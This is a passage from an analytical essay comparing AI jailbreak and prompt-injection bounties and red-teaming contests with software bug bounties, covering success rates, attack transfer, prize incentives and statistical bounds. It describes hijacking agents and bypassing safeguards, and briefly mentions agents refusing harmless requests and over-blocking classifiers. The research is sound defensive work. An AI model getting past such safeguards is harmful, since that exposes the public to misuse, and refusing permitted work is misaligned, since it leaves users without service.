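| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
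|---|---|---|
| Results published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The tasks and models were different, so the similar success rates don't mean that agents had failed to improve. Comparing models within the Arena is more informative. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, with at least one success in each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, with successes in 13 scenarios.

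The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus. Only 44 of the attacks had originally worked on Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern matches the results of the earlier challenge.

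Across all 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect resistance more than raw ability does.

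Successful attacks on each model in the Arena rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, whereas finds in HackerOne's public programs slow down after launch. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, and participants could reuse a working technique in the next scenario. In one extreme case, 63 nearly identical attacks from one person worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the Arena, like curl's bounty, relied heavily on a few people.

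### What each kind of prize encourages

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the $171,800 prize pool among several goals.

| Prize | Total | Effort it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most successes, with ties broken by speed | $86,000 | Attacking many models in many scenarios |
| An equal payment for each success | $45,000 | Volume, including from people who will never top a leaderboard |
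| $300 for being first to beat a model in all of one wave's scenarios | $25,800 | Speed and persistence against a single model |
| Examples of agents refusing harmless requests | $10,000 | Finding agents that are too cautious |
| $100 each for the first 50 successful newcomers | $5,000 | Recruiting |

Each participant could count only one success per model and scenario. This kept people from resubmitting the same attack on the same target, but it also strongly favored general techniques. A participant with one technique that worked on ten models in 20 scenarios would score 200, while one who found five different ways to beat a single model in a single scenario would score 1. A contest with these rules will therefore collect many attacks that transfer easily and few alternative ways of beating the same target.

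Equal payments have a similar effect. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 is divided equally among 3,000 successes, so each is worth $5, whether it took a minute against the weakest model or three days against the strongest. The $300 prizes partly corrected for this, but only one person could win each. People who started late had little chance of winning one unless a new model or wave of scenarios had just appeared.

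None of the prizes for attacks specifically rewarded new techniques. A study of automated attack tools, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), suggests that finding more attacks can help defenders less than finding more varied ones. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies in 40 tasks. The new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 tasks and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks had mostly been rewording a few tricks.

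The test was small, and people may get bored and stop repeating a trick sooner than a program would. But a person climbing a leaderboard has much the same incentive to repeat one that works. To encourage variety, the researchers sorted attacks by technique and gave the tool a higher reward for new techniques. A contest could do the same, but its judges would have to decide what counts as new. If they only compared wording, contestants could easily make an old attack pass as new by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

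Few people enter for the money alone. The 2025 challenge's prize pool comes to about $86 per participant, or $2.77 per successful attack. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year. He started because it amused him to see models fail. The 2025 challenge also offered its ten most successful participants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

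### Why a contest's success rate is not the rate in ordinary use

Every attempt in a contest is an attack, whereas most of what an agent reads in ordinary use is harmless. If one web page in 100,000 contained planted instructions and 5% of them worked, an agent that read 1,000 pages a day would be hijacked about once every five and a half years. A company running a million such agents would still see about 500 hijackings a day.

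Contestants also have advantages that most attackers lack. In the Arena, they could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organizers asked for separate filters and classifiers to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single chance.

A small public experiment shows how much the conditions can matter. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reported that none of about 6,000 attempts worked. At the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 would have worked. The assistant used the newer Opus 4.6, had explicit instructions not to obey emails, and probably told attackers much less about what it was doing.

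Real attackers also have advantages. A criminal can test an attack privately and send out only the version that works, while the contest's 3.2% average success rate includes every failed draft. The rerun attacks from Opus 4.5, which succeeded at least 44% of the time on other models, are a better guide to how often an attack tested this way would succeed.

Criminals can also automate their search for attacks, which the 2025 challenge prohibited. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models, on a copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test,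 but the result suggests that a contest limited to handwritten attacks could miss many effective ones.

### What organizers can publish, and what they have to leave out

An open competition can test many developers' models in the same scenarios and publish the results by name, whereas a developer's private bounty covers its own models, under its own rules and often a nondisclosure agreement. CAISI, the US testing body, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons help people choose a model for an agent. It also values new attacks by people who adapt to their target, because models learn to resist the fixed attacks in older tests.

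The organizer's independence matters for these comparisons. Gray Swan sells testing and security products to several of the developers it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses contest data to train its own attack and filtering products, although it stated in the rules of the 2025 challenge that it would not train its defenses on participants' attacks. When it launched a public tracker of model safety in December, Gray Swan (2026) said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

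Organizers disagree about how much data to release. Microsoft ran a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 to test specific defenses against prompt injection, and published the resulting data (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but only 95 complete attacks. These were all against Qwen, and none worked on a closed model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave UK AISI and CAISI everything. Restricting release this way limits misuse, but it also prevents outside researchers from fully checking the results.

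Simulated scenarios are also less realistic than finished products. Gray Swan's three-week IPI Black challenge is more realistic because it targets the complete agent software that companies deploy. In October 2026 the company also announced a challenge on its redesigned platform with a $300,000 prize pool, which it called its largest yet (Gray Swan's *Latest News*).

Dangerous knowledge is harder to simulate than the medical clerk's invented patient information, because someone who wins a contest on pathogens might learn how to make one more dangerous. Anthropic let the public try chemical weapons questions in its February 2025 demonstration, but for biology, both Anthropic and OpenAI now admit only people they have approved. An open contest could substitute harmless questions about similar laboratory methods, but a safeguard may treat those questions differently from the dangerous ones.

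## How bounties for models differ from bounties for software

The case for bounties comes from software and rests on five assumptions. The first three are that flaws are discrete, so a company can buy them one at a time, that a judge can verify each one, and that a fix removes it. The other two are that people who find flaws report them rather than using or selling them, and that these people resemble attackers closely enough to find the flaws attackers would have used. None of these assumptions is entirely true of software, and most hold less well for AI models.

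| Premise | Software | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are discrete | Usually | Rarely, because attacks blend into one another and work only some of the time |
| A judge can verify them | Yes, by running the exploit | Yes for hijacked agents, less reliably for dangerous advice |
| A fix removes them | Yes, for users who install it | A fix makes success rarer and may block harmless requests |
| Finders report them | Many do, although brokers pay more | Some do, while others post them online |
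| Finders resemble attackers | Partly | They have more skill than a novice but less than the best specialists |

### Flaws that work some of the time

Most software flaws are in a specific place in the code, though there are exceptions, such as the many variants of Spectre. Two people who report the same Chrome flaw have usually found the same mistake, and one repair resolves both reports. That is why Atefi and colleagues could count how often people rediscovered a flaw.

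A jailbreak or prompt injection can't be identified by a faulty line of code, which makes it hard to decide which attacks exploit the same flaw. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one person's 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. An organizer could reasonably count them as one flaw, nine, 21 or 63, so a bounty paid per flaw could cost up to 63 times as much depending on the counting rule. Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids this problem, but the developer then has to decide how many questions a jailbreak must get the model to answer.

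The success of an attack on a model is also measured as a rate, because a single success may be a fluke. Some software exploits are unreliable too, but one success is enough to prove that the flaw exists.

Even the success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of prompts from Anthropic's 2024 bounty against several versions of the model. Only about 16% of the prompts drew a passing answer from a model with no safety training, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the classifiers. The rate was about 14% with ordinary refusal training, 2% after the team added a classifier for prompts, and 0.5% with a second classifier for replies. The full set of safeguards therefore cut the success rate by a factor of about 32, though someone who saw only the 0.5% might have assumed a factor of 200.

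### Judging an answer that is dangerous to write down

At Pwn2Own, an exploit succeeds if it takes over the machine within the time limit. A judge can check many prompt injections in a similar way, by seeing whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. Dangerous advice is harder to judge. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, two submissions scored enough points to pass without mentioning the dangerous substance.

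*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to run such a test. The developer can hide the expected answer and penalize wrong submissions, since a real novice who followed bad instructions would lose time. It can hide the answer but allow repeated submissions, as Anthropic did. Or it can give testers the answer in advance, so they know when the model is wrong. The last option makes the task easiest, so it gives the most cautious estimate of the safeguards, but the developer then has to stop testers from pasting the answer into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

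Whichever method the developer chooses, someone has to hold a correct answer to compare with the model's, and storing that answer is dangerous. Storing a software exploit is dangerous too, but the exploit loses most of its usefulness once users install the fix. No update can do the same to instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, which remain useful indefinitely.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by choosing ten questions whose answers they did not consider hazardous in themselves. That protects the public, but the result from these substitute questions applies to dangerous ones only if the safeguards treat both kinds alike. Clymer and colleagues add that participants may be able to find answers to substitute questions elsewhere, such as on the internet, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

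### Retraining instead of patching

The Department of Defense fixed all 138 flaws found in its 2016 bounty trial within about five weeks of the trial's end. An engineer can test such a fix by rerunning the exploit.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla tried to measure whether removing individual flaws makes software safer overall. According to Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004), Rescorla assumed that flaws are scattered at random and argued that finding them does not reduce the total cost of security breaches. Ozment instead assumed that some flaws are easier to find than others, as the browser records also suggest.

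A model's developer usually responds to a jailbreak by retraining. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer adds each known jailbreak to the training data for the model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. Training on these examples may also stop similar attacks that nobody has reported, which fixing one line of code seldom does. But retraining only lowers the rate at which attacks succeed, and doesn't guarantee that none will.

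After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Software patches rarely disrupt legitimate use in this way, although Google did remove a feature when it disabled io_uring. If a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day and a new classifier wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, the fix interrupts 10,000 legitimate requests a day. That may be justified to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify for a minor jailbreak that a few dozen people know. A developer that paid for every jailbreak and fixed each one this way could gradually make its product useless.

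Developers of hosted models can update every user's model at once, which is a large advantage over software vendors. More than 200 million iPhones, for example, were still exposed to the DarkSword kit through flaws Apple had already fixed. A developer loses this advantage by releasing a model for anyone to download. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, users can cheaply remove such a model's trained-in refusals and turn off any separate classifiers, and the developer cannot patch the copies.

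### What finders do with a discovery

Apple has paid more than 800 researchers, even though brokers advertise prices several times its rewards. Some people who find flaws will always sell them elsewhere, but enough report them to make the program worthwhile.

Jailbreakers publish their findings more often than software bug hunters do. Pliny the Liberator posted a claimed bypass of Fable 5 within two days of its release, without waiting for a reward. Publishing a jailbreak alerts the developer quickly, but it also reveals the method to everyone else.

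A hunter can find a browser flaw without attacking anyone, but one who shows that a biology jailbreak works on a full set of questions has already obtained the answers. That is a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to screen participants in their biology bounties, even though screening excludes some skilled hobbyists.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer would then learn about techniques from people who never intended to report them. But buying jailbreaks would also give those people a reason to produce more, and a seller could keep selling copies until the developer had a fix.

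### Which attackers the hunters stand in for

Attackers and bounty hunters look for somewhat different software flaws. In Firefox, flaws that attackers had exploited were more than twice as likely to be critical as flaws that outsiders reported.

How to interpret the results of a model bounty depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. A novice who wants help with a weapon is probably less skilled at jailbreaking than an experienced bounty hunter, so a test by hunters should overstate what a novice could do alone. But if one specialist publishes a technique that works, thousands of people can copy it, so the developer also needs to know what the best specialists can do.

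Bounties have been worse at measuring that. In one of Anthropic's rounds, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. The UK AI Security Institute, which works with developers to test safeguards, found dozens of vulnerabilities in biology safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, including new universal jailbreaks. Its testers may have had better access than bounty hunters, so the difference in results may not reflect skill alone.

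### What a bounty nobody wins can show

When nobody claims a software bounty, the company usually can't tell how much people searched for bugs. A developer that hosts its own model can tell much more, because its logs record the failed attempts, as Anthropic's did in 2024.

With an estimate of the hours, a developer can calculate how often finds might occur. Suppose that they come at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in *H* hours is then *e*^(−*λH*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance to 5%:

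$$e^{-\lambda H} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}$$

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, at least one find would have turned up more than 95% of the time. (Capture-recapture can't help here, because it needs finds to compare.)

The upper bound is one find per 1,000 hours for the 3,000 hours that Anthropic reported for its 2024 prototype, and one per 333 hours for the 1,000 hours of testing before the release of Fable 5. Even a rate this low could produce many finds in a widely used product. If 10,000 outsiders each spent ten hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5, the bounty's result would be consistent with as many as 300 finds in those 100,000 hours, or with none. One find could matter almost as much as 300 if the finder posted the technique online.

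The same formula applies to individual attempts. A developer that wants to be 95% confident that a known jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time needs to see it fail about 300 times in a row.

The bound depends on the assumption that every hour of searching is equally productive. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 hours come from people with no chance of succeeding, and ten come from a specialist who finds a jailbreak every 20 hours on average. This bounty has a 61% chance of ending without a winner. If it does, the developer would calculate a maximum rate of one find per 333 hours, but a group made up entirely of such specialists would find about 17 jailbreaks in 333 hours. The calculation is still correct for another group with the same mix of skill, but future attackers may have a different mix.

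Some attacks may also take longer than any participant is willing to work, and many short searches do not add up to a long one. Active participants in Anthropic's 2024 round searched for about 26 hours each on average. In a later round, on different classifiers, a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find. If the earlier system had been equally hard to break, a typical participant would have stopped about when success became likely.

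Low pay makes this worse. The top reward in 2024 was $15,000, or $5 an hour over 3,000 hours. Partial payments raised the actual average to about $20 an hour. A specialist who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere would lose money by spending more than 100 hours on the search, even if certain of winning the full $15,000. A bounty of that size therefore provides little evidence about attacks that take several hundred hours to develop.

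The bound also applies only to the system that people tested. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the 2024 prototype, but when Anthropic let the public attack a version that refused far fewer requests, someone found one within a week. Attackers' methods also change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours people had spent searching by hand are a poor guide to what someone could find with it.

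A bounty without a winner is better evidence that a system is secure if the same participants have shown that they can break something similar, as FAR.AI did with its attacks on Grok. A bounty organizer could check this by including an older system with a known weakness. If participants broke the old system in a day but failed on the new one for a month, their failure would probably be due to a difference between the systems. If they failed on both, the organizer would learn that it had recruited the wrong people or paid them too little.

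### Using a reward to measure the cost of breaking in

A bounty might show how expensive a system's flaws are to find, even if it can't show that the system has none. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it.

A company could establish a minimum cost of breaking in by offering a fixed reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stopped. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to look, so an unclaimed $10,000 reward would suggest that breaking in costs at least $10,000. Buying a working exploit establishes a maximum, because a criminal could have bought it for the same price. By this reasoning, Google's $250,000 payment to XBOW in October 2026 showed that a full attack on Chrome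 cost no more than that at the time.

To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it until someone claimed it. Ozment recognized this as an auction in which many sellers compete for one buyer. A hunter who waits can get a higher reward but risks losing it to someone else who reports the same flaw first. In Ozment's example, a company's reward has grown to $1,018 after 32 days without a report, and the company advertises the figure to customers as a measure of security.

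Ozment also listed five basic problems with the idea. It could be expensive, since a company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to pay it for every flaw reported. Frequent repairs could make a secure product look insecure. The company would have to pay for reports it used to get free, and people might pose as testers to get free copies of its software. Finally, if Rescorla was right, the extra searching might not make anyone safer.

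Reuse also makes it harder to judge an AI model's security by the cost of breaking it. Schechter wrote that a system costing $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but added in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. People can reuse a universal jailbreak at almost no cost until the developer blocks it. If it cost $50,000 to develop and 1,000 people shared the cost, each would pay only $50. Buyers of software exploits can share costs too. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) took a reported price of $4,000 as the value of a Windows flaw, but the sellers were offering the exploit to anyone who would pay, so finding it could have cost much more than the price of one copy.

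Current model bounties also don't follow Schechter's procedure. OpenAI did not say whether anyone had claimed its $25,000 biology reward before doubling it, so outsiders can't tell whether $25,000 was a minimum or a maximum.

Böhme (2006), in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, considered prediction markets as well as markets for flaws. Danchev (2006) quotes one of Böhme's examples, a contract that pays €100 if a working remote exploit exists on a set date for a specified version of ssh, a program for logging in to other computers. If traders will pay €20 for it, they collectively put the chance of an exploit at about 20%. Such a market, unlike a bounty, gives people who search and find nothing a reason to reveal it, since they can profit by betting against an exploit.

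The contract would be hard to adapt to models. Traders would need an agreed judge of what counts as a jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a bet on whether one exists would have a nearly certain outcome. Traders could instead bet on whether a named group of testers will find one within 40 hours. Someone with a secret jailbreak could also profit by buying contracts before revealing it, which might encourage disclosure but would also reward delaying it.

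### Measuring effort in hours

The institute itself measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biology safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a technique that was already public. The second system's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

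This progress was limited to certain systems and subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The institute attributes the gains mainly to how much developers invest in defenses.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), republished from The New York Times in May, reports that the team more recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. Topics outside biology had taken only ten minutes on the earlier model, so OpenAI may have extended stronger defenses to hacking. But the models, requests and possibly the testers were different, and two figures are too few to establish a trend.

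Hours have some advantages over prices because they don't depend on how many people heard about a reward or trusted the company to pay it. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $2,100, far less than the rewards Anthropic and OpenAI offer. By Schechter's reasoning, someone should have claimed those rewards quickly, which suggests that few people with the necessary skill were competing for them, or that the bounties set a harder task.

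But the time needed to develop an attack depends heavily on who is doing it. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Counting hours of human work also leaves out automated work. In one test that The Star describes, the team used a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts. As automation improves, the human hours needed could fall even if the safeguards stay just as strong.

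FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the cost in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its announcement, says in its full title that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". Someone breaking into a bank has to defeat the bank's software, while someone looking for dangerous advice can start with the model that is cheapest to jailbreak. The high cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 therefore protects the public only when weaker or less guarded models can't provide the same help.

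### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could base one on how much effort it takes to defeat the system's safeguards.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer tells testers when it would have suspended their accounts, but leaves the accounts open and adds the time a real attacker would lose getting a new one. The result is a curve for each tester that shows the number of answers obtained against time spent.

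The developer next estimates how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to work and how likely they are to succeed. The expected annual damage is

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds, and *f*~T~(*t*) describes how long people are willing to work. Safeguards change *p*(*t*), because an attacker has to work longer to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and again with no model at all. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

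Suppose a project requires 100 answers and an attacker can use two a day, so it takes 50 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds an average of one day per answer, it takes 150. If 20% of attackers would work for 50 days but only 4% for 150, the safeguards stop four-fifths of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. If someone published a universal jailbreak that took a day to learn and then worked every time, the project would take 51 days and nearly all of that benefit would disappear.

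For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, and suggest using a bounty for part of it. They would also hire contractors, paid a wage plus a bonus for success. The developer would recruit people with proven skill, tell them at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could learn, and pay them large sums for successful attacks. It would exclude anyone who owned shares in the company. A $15,000 prize spread over thousands of hours would only weakly support such an argument. Most bounty organizers also don't publish how long unsuccessful participants searched, although a developer with good logs could use that information privately.

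The developer in the example promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk exceeded the limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. The argument is much weaker for harms that require only a few answers from the model. If a model could write a damaging exploit in one reply, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases unsolved.

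They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It may be impossible to estimate well how many people attempt to make a weapon each year and how long they persist. Even so, the model's assumptions are visible, whereas a developer that cites only an unclaimed bounty leaves its assumptions about attackers' skill and persistence unstated.

### The value of delay without proof

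Testing can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain, an old objection that Ozment accepted for any reasonably complex software. The objection is stronger for models, because the UK AI Security Institute keeps finding universal jailbreaks and Anthropic itself says that making a model fully robust is probably impossible.

Schechter answered that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." People have limited time, money and skill, so a safeguard that makes an attack 40 times slower will stop some of them, even though a specialist could still get through. Someone who needs a jailbreak to work for months also risks the developer noticing and closing the account. This argument is convincing when the attacker is an impatient novice, but much less so when the attacker is a government with a team of specialists or a novice who can download a finished jailbreak.

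The institute also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but few attackers can use it. How long the buffer lasts depends partly on when someone releases a comparable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The institute cited outside estimates that such models were four to eight months behind the leading ones. Software maintainers could fix many flaws in that time if they had early access to the same tools, as Project Glasswing's partners do. Preparing for new biological threats would probably take longer, so the same delay would help less.
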